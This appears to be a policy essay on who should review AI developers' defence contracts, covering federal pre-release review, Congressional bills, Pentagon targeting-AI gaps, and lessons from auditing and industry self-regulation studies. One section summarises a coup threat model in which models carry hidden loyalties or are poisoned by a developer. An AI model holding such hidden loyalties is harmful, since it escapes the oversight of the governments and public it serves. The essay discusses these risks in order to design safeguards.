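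The federal government already examines some models before release, though no statute requires it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. A week after Trump's defence memorandum, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until 1 July. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were preparing further safety measures in secret, while lawmakers criticised an "ad-hoc" strategy.

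In this arrangement, the government reviews products that it also buys. It has a strong reason to check whether a model could help someone attack its networks, but much less reason to ask what its own officers might do with the model.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, describes three proposals before Congress that would give the government firmer powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards for developers, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require them to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against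 third parties.

Going by that description, all three proposals apply to models and their developers, so the government might block a dangerous model before the Pentagon could buy it. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, might miss a version that a company builds only for the military, because that version may never be released publicly. None of the three would have the regulator review how the Pentagon uses a model. Even the liability rule might not help someone whose house an army bombed based on a model's output, because the officers intended the strike.

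The strength of the standards body that Demis Hassabis has proposed would depend on how closely it followed his example, FINRA. FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokerage firms, but federal law requires almost every firm that deals with the public to join, and a government agency approves its rules. It can fine or expel members. An AI developer could leave a voluntary scheme but not a body like this. However, Hassabis wants the proposed body to oversee the developers of the most advanced models, so it would review defence contracts only if its founders added them to its remit.

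### Voluntary and statutory review compared

The clearest advantage of review required by law is that it can compel disclosure. A court could make the Pentagon produce its reasons for excluding Anthropic, whereas Turner's review body could only advise the company not to sign if it never received the army's legal memoranda. But legal duties need someone to enforce them. Trump broke a statute when he dismissed the inspectors general, and they still lost their jobs.

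Official reviewers also have better access to secrets, but they may be unable to tell the public what they found, and they often lack staff who understand the technology. The 2026 defence act set up a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for advanced AI, including rules for its oversight, but gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June 2026 that it had met, although the Pentagon was not required to announce meetings. A developer's researchers know the model far better than most officials do, and would notice sooner if someone had trained it to stop refusing requests.

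Independence is harder to judge, because a reviewer of a defence contract ought to be independent of both the company, which wants the revenue, and the department, which wants the model. Under Directive 3000.09 the reviewers are senior Pentagon officials, whose department wants the weapon. An outside assessor hired by a company is somewhat independent of the government but needs the company's goodwill. Federal judges come closest to being independent of both, because neither can dismiss them, but they hear only the cases that someone brings. Congressional committees are formally independent of the company, and how hard they press the Pentagon tends to depend on which political party controls them.

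A statute can punish a company that refuses to cooperate, whereas a voluntary reviewer can usually only embarrass it. The law's advantage is smaller for military uses of AI, because the EU's fines don't apply to purely military systems and most of the American bodies that oversee the Pentagon can only report or recommend. The clearest sanctions in this area fall on companies that set limits on how their AI is used. Accounts of Trump's June memorandum disagreed about when agencies must end a contract, but its text supports the Council on Foreign Relations' reading. It applies to companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, so a single request for a limit should not be enough. The memorandum also covers subcontractors and lets agencies grant exceptions of up to a year.

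Laws generally last longer than company policies. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that only legislation can outlast both a change of supplier and a change of president. If one company refuses a use, the government can buy from another. Rozenshtein adds that Congress has imposed some reporting duties but has not decided which military uses of AI to allow. Writing a week before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, he thought it wrong for a defence secretary and a chief executive to decide those uses by bargaining.

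Legal requirements tend to last, which is a drawback when the technology changes every few months. Under the 2026 defence act, a Pentagon team has until June 2027 to write a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. The department may have replaced many of those systems several times by then. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could give detailed rules an expiry date after one or two years, which would force lawmakers to reconsider them. A company can revise its own standards in a week, which is useful if it does so honestly.

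Review required by law could also, in principle, cover more companies. A rule for everything the Pentagon buys would apply to integrators, small suppliers and developers who have never promised anything. But a voluntary reviewer can examine uses that are legal. Turner's standard on profiling, for example, would forbid some searches of purchased data that current American law allows. A company can also apply its standards to every foreign army and police force it supplies, which American oversight of the Pentagon doesn't cover.

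### Who would examine a model that ranks targets?

Suppose an American command uses a language model to read intelligence reports and rank 200 possible targets. Officers choose targets from the list, and aircraft attack them. The table lists which official reviewers might examine the model.

| Reviewer | Basis | Would they examine this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers who review weapons | Pentagon policy; a treaty in most other countries | Only if they class a ranking tool as a weapon, means or method of warfare |
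| Senior officials under Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Probably not, because officers choose the targets |
| Operational testing office | Statute | Only if the model is part of a programme the office oversees |
| Pentagon team for assessing AI models | 2026 defence act | By January 2028, if at least 500 people use it each year |
| Surveillance court | Statute | No; at most, the judges see how agencies collected some of the intelligence |
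| Pentagon inspector general | Statute | Possibly, after the command has begun using it |
| Congressional committees | Constitution and statute | Possibly, if they learn of it |
| European Commission, California and New York | Statute | The underlying model at most, not this use of it |

The command's own lawyers would normally also advise on individual strikes, but they would check the target, not the software that ranked it highly.

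The main gap is that Directive 3000.09 applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and a language model on an office computer isn't part of one. The directive does mention software that points out or ranks targets, but only as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, which don't need the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A broader definition wouldn't necessarily close the gap. One bill before the U.S. Congress covers systems that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention, but only if they are weapon systems.

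The threshold of 500 users creates another gap because, as Basumallik and colleagues note, some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A model that 40 planners use to choose targets would fall below the threshold, while a translation tool for the whole department would easily exceed it.

Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon used a lot of AI decision support to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Planners with different expertise ordinarily check one another's work, he says, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached a decision. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, wants Congress to oversee these tools but worries that it would be slow to loosen the limits as the tools improve.

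The bill closest to filling the gap is the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the yearly act that authorises defence spending. Section 1513 of a subcommittee's May 2026 draft would make the Pentagon extend its policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The section lists target development as an example, so it would clearly cover the model in the table. The new policy would have to cover approval, testing, ways for operators to override a system, and records for tracing what happened. The department would report to the defence committees twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Another section would create a programme for reporting AI failures.

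This would be a "big change", as Clark says, but the Pentagon would still write the criteria, carry out the reviews and decide which systems pass. It would have a year to produce the policy and would not have to suspend anything in the meantime.

The Senate committee's version is stricter about weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The bill would put the directive's review process into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It largely follows a proposal from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in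 rival Democratic bills. Basumallik and colleagues note that the bill does not address the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them.

In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong limits in the final act. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which still needed the approval of both chambers. Negotiators can rewrite or drop what either committee proposed, so the two committees' versions are evidence only of what lawmakers wanted in the summer.

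Neither version, as its drafters and analysts describe it, would have anyone examine the supplier's role. Officials might establish that the ranking tool was unreliable without asking whether its developer knew this when signing the contract. A company's own review body could ask that question before the sale, which is the best reason to want one even if Congress acts.

### How a voluntary code became a contract clause

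Governments can also impose duties on suppliers through purchasing rules. Allenhöfer suggests requiring bidders to comply with the law of war and favouring those whose systems are easier to trace and audit. American defence contractors have already seen a voluntary promise become a purchasing rule.

In the mid-1980s the US defence industry was in disgrace over inflated bills and fraud. President Reagan appointed a commission, led by Hewlett-Packard co-founder David Packard, that urged contractors to govern themselves better. In 1986, 32 large contractors signed the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct. They promised to adopt written codes of ethics, train their staff, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, disclose violations to the government and share what worked. They also agreed to answer a yearly questionnaire, have independent accountants or a similar organisation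 review their answers, and have an external body publish the results for the industry as a whole.

The promises did not end misconduct. In 1988 the FBI made public Operation Ill Wind, an investigation of bribery in defence purchasing that led to dozens of convictions. But the compliance practices spread, partly because from 1991 federal sentencing guidelines offered lower fines to companies with effective compliance programmes.

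The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, began requiring written ethics codes for many large contracts in December 2007, 21 years after the initiative started. A year later it added a duty to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes. A contractor whose managers knowingly fail to disclose it can lose the right to bid. These rules require codes, training, internal controls and reports to the government, but the part of the initiative most like external review, a yearly outside check with published results, stayed voluntary.

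The government also had a simpler motive in that case, because it was the victim of the fraud. A clause requiring outside review of AI contracts could restrict what the government itself does, and the Pentagon has spent 2026 removing such restrictions. Congress would probably have to require the clause. It intervened on a small point in 2008, when it passed a law to stop officials from exempting commercial products and work done entirely abroad from the disclosure rule.

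## Should a company accept outside review of its defence work?

Congress has not required outside review of AI contracts, so each developer has to decide whether to accept it. People who argue about that decision often have different powers in mind. A reviewer might examine what the company promised, signed and knew, and whether its public account is true, or might be able to block some government uses of its model. A company can grant the power to examine without the power to block, just as an auditor can report that a firm's accounts are wrong without running the firm. Some of the best-known objections to review are objections to a private veto over the government, and they are much weaker against a reviewer who only examines the company.

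### Consistency and concentrated power

OpenAI itself made the argument from consistency when it wrote that more capable systems need stronger oversight and that it applies this principle to its own work. In the same announcement, it said oversight matters especially in national security because decisions may involve secrecy and mistakes can have grave consequences. Both reasons apply equally to the contracts under which it supplies its models. In its July principles, OpenAI added that "a small group of private actors" should not settle how governments use AI. Executives who write and interpret a company's limits, and keep the precedents internal, closely resemble such a group.

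OpenAI could reply that legislators and courts are better suited to oversee it than reviewers it has picked, but hardly any official reviewer asks what a developer knew when it signed a contract. The argument that a company should accept the oversight it calls for is more limited than it seems. A company that never called for oversight can refuse it without contradicting itself, and one that did could become consistent again by calling for less.

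The argument about power applies to every developer. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and those people could refuse. If AI systems do enough of that work, a leader may no longer need them. Officials might deploy systems that obey one leader instead of the law, someone might train a hidden loyalty into a model that many agencies then adopt, or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves.

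Developers can't see much of what the state does in secret, and the state can't easily see how developers train their models, so problems on either side would be hard to notice. Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that because the American military mostly rents its AI, it has limited capacity to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael raised a similar worry on a podcast, saying that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it ineffective for the military. He was arguing against depending on Anthropic, but if suppliers can do this, the government should want outsiders to inspect all of them, including the ones it gets on with.

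Nothing like these scenarios has happened, and nobody can say how likely they are. Guarding against them would also require a more independent reviewer than most companies have in mind. Reviewers offer little protection against a chief executive who can overrule or replace them. Reading contracts would not reveal a loyalty hidden in a model's weights. Davidson and his co-authors recommend technical audits to find such loyalties, and they want armies to buy from several suppliers so that no single developer can compromise all their systems.

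### Catching mistakes early

OpenAI also described how an AI system can act on outdated information or a badly specified goal so quickly that people checking by hand notice only after the damage has grown. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, wrote in February 2026 that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Refuses to Bend to Pentagon on AI Safeguards*. The models have improved a good deal since then, but the armed forces are also using them for more tasks.

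In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) argues for extra checks by comparison with other risky industries. Castro points out that such industries normally combine internal controls, technical fail-safes, audits and legal review, so each layer can catch what another missed. Castro is a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate funders.

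Outside review helps only if it fails for different reasons than the officers' own checks. As an invented example, suppose officers catch 90 of every 100 bad target recommendations. A reviewer later samples the records and finds a flaw, and fixing it would stop five of the ten that the officers miss. But if the reviewer sees only the cropped image and confidence score that the officers saw, the reviewer will probably miss the same ten.

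An outside reviewer is most useful when they have evidence that the customer lacks, such as test results from other deployments or complaints from engineers. Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would let any employee who works on the relevant AI report a suspected breach, anonymously if they wished, and would give the review body's staff ten business days to assess it. A reviewer without such evidence may do harm by reassuring everyone, as Microsoft's first review of its Israeli military business did.

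### When a promise is worth believing

Turner says the purpose of his review body is to produce "justified trust". A simple model helps show when outsiders would have reason to trust a company's promise about its defence work.

Suppose an AI company has promised not to let any customer use its model to profile people who aren't suspected of anything. A customer offers a larger contract if the company quietly allows it. Let G be what the company gains by breaking its promise, p the chance that outsiders find out, and L what the company loses if they do, through departing staff, lost customers and lawsuits. Let K be any penalty the customer imposes for keeping the promise, beyond the lost contract.

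If the company breaks the promise, it can expect G − pL. If it keeps the promise, it gets −K. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when

pL > G + K.

The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. Exposure always costs the company 1,000, and breaking the promise always gains it 100.

| Situation | Chance of exposure (p) | Expected loss from breaking (pL) | Gain plus penalty (G + K) | Does the promise hold? |
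|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified work, no reviewer | 8% | 80 | 100 | No |
| Unclassified work, outside reviewer | 40% | 400 | 100 | Yes |
| Classified work, no reviewer | 2% | 20 | 100 | No |
| Classified work, outside reviewer | 15% | 150 | 100 | Yes, narrowly |
| Classified work, outside reviewer, retaliation of 500 | 15% | 150 | 600 | No |
| Unclassified work, outside reviewer, retaliation of 500 | 40% | 400 | 600 | No |

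Review makes the promise believable by raising the chance that a breach would be exposed, but secrecy removes much of that gain. Government retaliation does more damage than secrecy here. If the penalty for keeping the promise were 500, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 60% for the promise to be believable. If the penalty were above 900, even certain exposure would not be enough, because the company would lose more by keeping its word than by being caught breaking it. A better reviewer can't solve that problem, but courts or Congress could by limiting how the government may punish a supplier. The appeals court's September ruling against Anthropic moved the law in the opposite direction.

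Reviewers may also wrongly report a breach by a company that kept its promise. If they do so with probability q, keeping the promise also carries an expected loss, and the condition becomes (p − q)L > G + K. In the fourth row, a false alarm rate of 6% would reduce the left side from 150 to 90, and the promise would no longer hold. Careless reviewers can therefore be worse than their detection rate suggests, because false alarms reduce the benefit of keeping the promise.

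Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is an awkward case for the model. The Pentagon made its demand publicly, so everyone would have known if the company had given in, and p was close to 1. SecurityWeek noted that Amodei could have lost trust by giving in, particularly among the skilled staff who had joined because of the company's promises. Perhaps Anthropic's leaders thought that loss would exceed the billions they now say the designation may cost. They may also have expected a court to stop the government. But Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede", and the inequality has no term for conscience. Some people keep promises even when they would gain more by breaking them, but outsiders can't easily tell in advance who those people are, so they might still want a reviewer.

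Another weakness is that the company can usually get rid of its reviewer. An executive who plans to break a promise could first cut the reviewers' budget, making detection less likely again. Turner's rule that management must give AI staff 30 days' notice of such a change makes this harder, because the notice is itself a warning that something may be wrong.

### Who decides what an army does with AI

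Michael made the democratic objection to reporters in February 2026, as covered in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He argued that Congress writes the bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and everyone else complies. In his view, a company that adds its own policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" makes a decision that belongs to elected officials. Hegseth was blunter in a January speech that Castro quotes: "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

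Rozenshtein makes the strongest version of this objection, though he has little sympathy for how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. He argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. If vendors may restrict one government on grounds of conscience, they may also restrict the next. He asks people who like Anthropic's limits to imagine a different president in 2029 and a supplier that refuses to let its AI help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights.

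This is a strong argument against giving a supplier control over operations. Anthropic accepts it, at least in words. SecurityWeek quotes Amodei's statement that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions". But it isn't an argument against letting outsiders check whether a company told the truth about its contract, or whether its executives overruled their own experts, because an elected government loses no authority when the public learns those things.

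Advice not to sign a contract is a harder case. Rozenshtein and Castro hold that a company may choose what it sells, just as the government may choose what it buys. If several suppliers can do the job, a reviewer who persuades one to decline changes little beyond that company's conduct. If only one can, the same advice comes close to a veto. Toh and Mullins think the military depends so heavily on a few firms that it sometimes has little room to switch. The government could reduce this problem by keeping several suppliers or rebuilding some of its own technical capacity, as they recommend.

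Michael's appeal to Congress also covers less than he suggests, because Congress has left most of these questions to the executive's own lawyers. Suppliers already set some limits that no statute requires. Castro notes that aerospace and cybersecurity contractors routinely attach safety standards and operating limits to what they sell. An aircraft maker, for example, specifies the speeds and loads its aircraft can bear, though it doesn't choose the missions. Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons resembles that kind of limit. A ban on lawful surveillance is different because it rests on a view about what the government ought to do, so the democratic objection has more force there.

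Michael told the same reporters that the Pentagon does want guardrails, provided they are "tuned for military applications". Outside reviewers could help both sides tune them by reporting whether a model's refusals block legitimate work and whether they stop abuses.

### Interrupted operations

An army can't wait for a committee's review while a missile is in the air. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a defence official who said Michael had asked Anthropic whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a ballistic missile heading for the United States. The official said Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. Michael has also cited a laser that shoots down drones by itself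 to protect a base while soldiers sleep.

A reviewer who reads contracts before they are signed, or samples records months later, plays no part in an officer's decision to use a weapon, whatever Amodei said. Turner's standard on force also exempts automated defences against incoming weapons, so a company that follows it could supply both systems in these examples.

The objection still applies to Turner's 72-hour power to suspend a customer. Even if executives restricted only some functions, a commander would reasonably ask how they could know which ones were safe to restrict during a battle.

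A company could give up the right to suspend service during operations and act on a finding of misuse only when the customer wants a new task, a new model or a renewal. Reviewers would then pose almost no risk to an operation, but a breach they found in the second month of a one-year contract might continue for another ten months. This arrangement may be the most a supplier can get from the Pentagon at present, given the June memorandum's restrictions on disabling AI.

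### Leaks

Justice Harry Blackmun gave a good reason for keeping outsiders away from secrets in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a submarine-base worker whom the Navy had denied a clearance. He wrote for the majority that deciding whom to trust means predicting how a person will behave, and that people outside the responsible agency can't judge how much risk of error is acceptable. A reviewer adds to that risk even without a veto, so limiting reviewers' powers doesn't answer the objection.

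How much outside reviewers add to the risk of a leak depends on the size of the programme. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year. In a programme with 2,000 people, the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 18%, and three reviewers would raise it by about 0.025 percentage points. In a programme with 20 people, they would raise it from 0.20% to 0.23%, an increase of about 15%.

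Reviewers may be more likely to leak than the average person with access, because their job is to look for misconduct and people who find it sometimes go to the press. But an engineer who can report a concern to a cleared reviewer has less reason to take it to a newspaper. The leaks that exposed Microsoft's work for Unit 8200 came after Microsoft's own processes had missed the problem.

A company can keep the risk of leaks small by having reviewers read classified papers on the customer's premises, take no copies, and leave the most closely held programmes to official inspectors. Reviewers can also answer many useful questions without seeing secrets, such as whether the company followed its own procedure before it signed a contract. The risk is therefore a reason to limit what reviewers see, but a poor reason to refuse outside review.

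### The less careful rival

Rozenshtein writes that if a careful company turns down a contract, the government "will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". The record mostly supports this. Palantir quickly took over Google's Project Maven contract after Google left in 2018, according to Toh and Mullins. Fortune reported that by early May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to those in Google's classified deal, and only Anthropic had refused. If a reviewer persuades one company to refuse a contract, a less careful company may supply AI for the same use.

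Rozenshtein's argument is about refusing contracts, but a company can accept review without refusing many. If reviewers take ten days to read a contract and the company then signs it, no rival gains anything, and the public or the staff learn what the company agreed to. A company could lose business if a customer disliked being examined at all, which is possible for classified work, but that loss would be smaller than the one Rozenshtein has in mind.

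Replacing a model can also be slow. Toh and Mullins wrote in October 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. The department had by then moved most of its classified work to other models, but a system can work less well on a new model. Either way, Anthropic's refusal burdened the Pentagon and delayed it by some months, but did not prevent it from doing what it wanted.

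Developers could change this by acting together. Employees of OpenAI and Google recognised this during the dispute, when they accused the Pentagon in an open letter of dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in". If every capable supplier accepted the same outside reviewers, none would lose work to a competitor for it, and the government could hardly blacklist them all. Turner thought the first company to adopt his Framework would either take a competitive risk or gain an early advantage, depending on whether Congress later legislated, but so far companies have seen mainly the risk.

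### Reviewers whom the company chooses and pays

Limiting a reviewer to the company's own conduct does not make the reviewer honest. If anything, it makes the problem worse, because the company under review usually also picks the reviewer. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) argue that an auditor has a reason to misreport what it finds when it is chosen by a firm, paid by it and reports to it. They tested this in an experiment with real auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

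Since 1996, a court order had required factories there with a high potential for pollution to file a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent their report to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But factories hired and paid their own auditors. An audit cost them about 24,000 rupees on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

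The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

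The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 93% of the ordinary factories met the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but repeat measurements found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at factories that had not hired them, so the arrangements themselves made a difference, not just the choice of more honest people. The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones. But some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported far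 more particulate readings just below the limit than the repeat measurements found there.

A developer could copy this by paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign its reviewers, and having another team re-examine a random fifth of the reviewers' cases. None of the reviews described earlier has all three features, although Meta's Oversight Board is funded through a trust.

The comparison has limits. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and a higher fee together, so they can't say how much each contributed. An AI company that only paid its reviewers through a trust might see little change. Pollution readings can also be checked by measuring again, but two honest reviewers could look at the same targeting system and disagree about whether officers exercise real judgement over each strike, so a different result from a repeat review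 wouldn't show that either reviewer was biased.

The regulator also mattered, because it received the audits and had a record of punishing offenders. In the year before the experiment, about one factory in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Factories cleaned up because an honest report could lead to such a punishment. An honest report on an AI company's defence contract may go to executives who can ignore it. Better incentives for reviewers would make the report more reliable, but would not give anyone a reason to act on it.

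Reviewers paid by the company do not always flatter it. Covington's 2025 review for Microsoft did not, though leaked documents had perhaps already made a clean result implausible. Law firms also have reputations to lose. But a company that pays its own reviewer has to persuade outsiders that its review is an exception, and the Gujarat results suggest they should not accept the company's assurance alone.

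### Whether voluntary review delays law

Castro argues that a company's own ethical commitments can't replace public policy, and that surveillance powers and rules for autonomous weapons belong in law. Wang and colleagues, who scored AI companies on their promises to the White House, warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Lawmakers who believe the company has acted may turn to other problems, delaying legislation.

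The chemical industry tried something similar, and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) measured the results. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989, the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

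Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing their waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outside check was required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not expelled any for failing to meet the requirements.

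King and Lenox tested whether this worked using data on toxic chemical releases, which American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each is and compared every facility with others of its size and type. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

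Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, which proves little by itself, since a firm with a problem has the most to gain from help. But members improved no faster than non-members afterwards, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they advise caution about saying the programme did harm. They are more confident that it didn't speed up members' progress.

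The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. They also raise the possibility that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless firms look alike.

King and Lenox compare chemical firms with nuclear operators. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and by most accounts it made the plants safer. It covered few companies, they competed less than chemical firms did, and a powerful regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its own assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox hypothesise that self-regulation needs penalties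 and "informed outsiders" to impose them.

By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had helped bring about the reform. He found that the more successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance and rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

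For AI companies, the Responsible Care study is evidence against signing up to principles that nobody checks. It is much weaker evidence against a scheme with outside assessors, since Responsible Care had none in the years studied. It also covers only one case, and the researchers counted emissions, not accidents. A defence contract can go wrong in ways that are more like an accident than a steady flow of pollution.

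King and Lenox did not test whether Responsible Care delayed any law, so the objection about delay remains a plausible guess. The trade association had an interest in delay because it was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation. The defence industry's ethics initiative came long before the government's own rule on ethics codes, but it could have either delayed the rule or shown officials what to require.

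A company can set up its review so that it is less likely to delay legislation. An adequate statute would supersede Turner's Framework, but a company waiting for one has no duty to help bring it about. The company could ask its reviewers to publish, as far as secrecy allows, a list of the uses they objected to that current law permits, which would show legislators where the gaps are. It could also support a law requiring every supplier to report basic facts about its defence work. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a statute required both to report their emissions, and no equivalent record exists for military AI.
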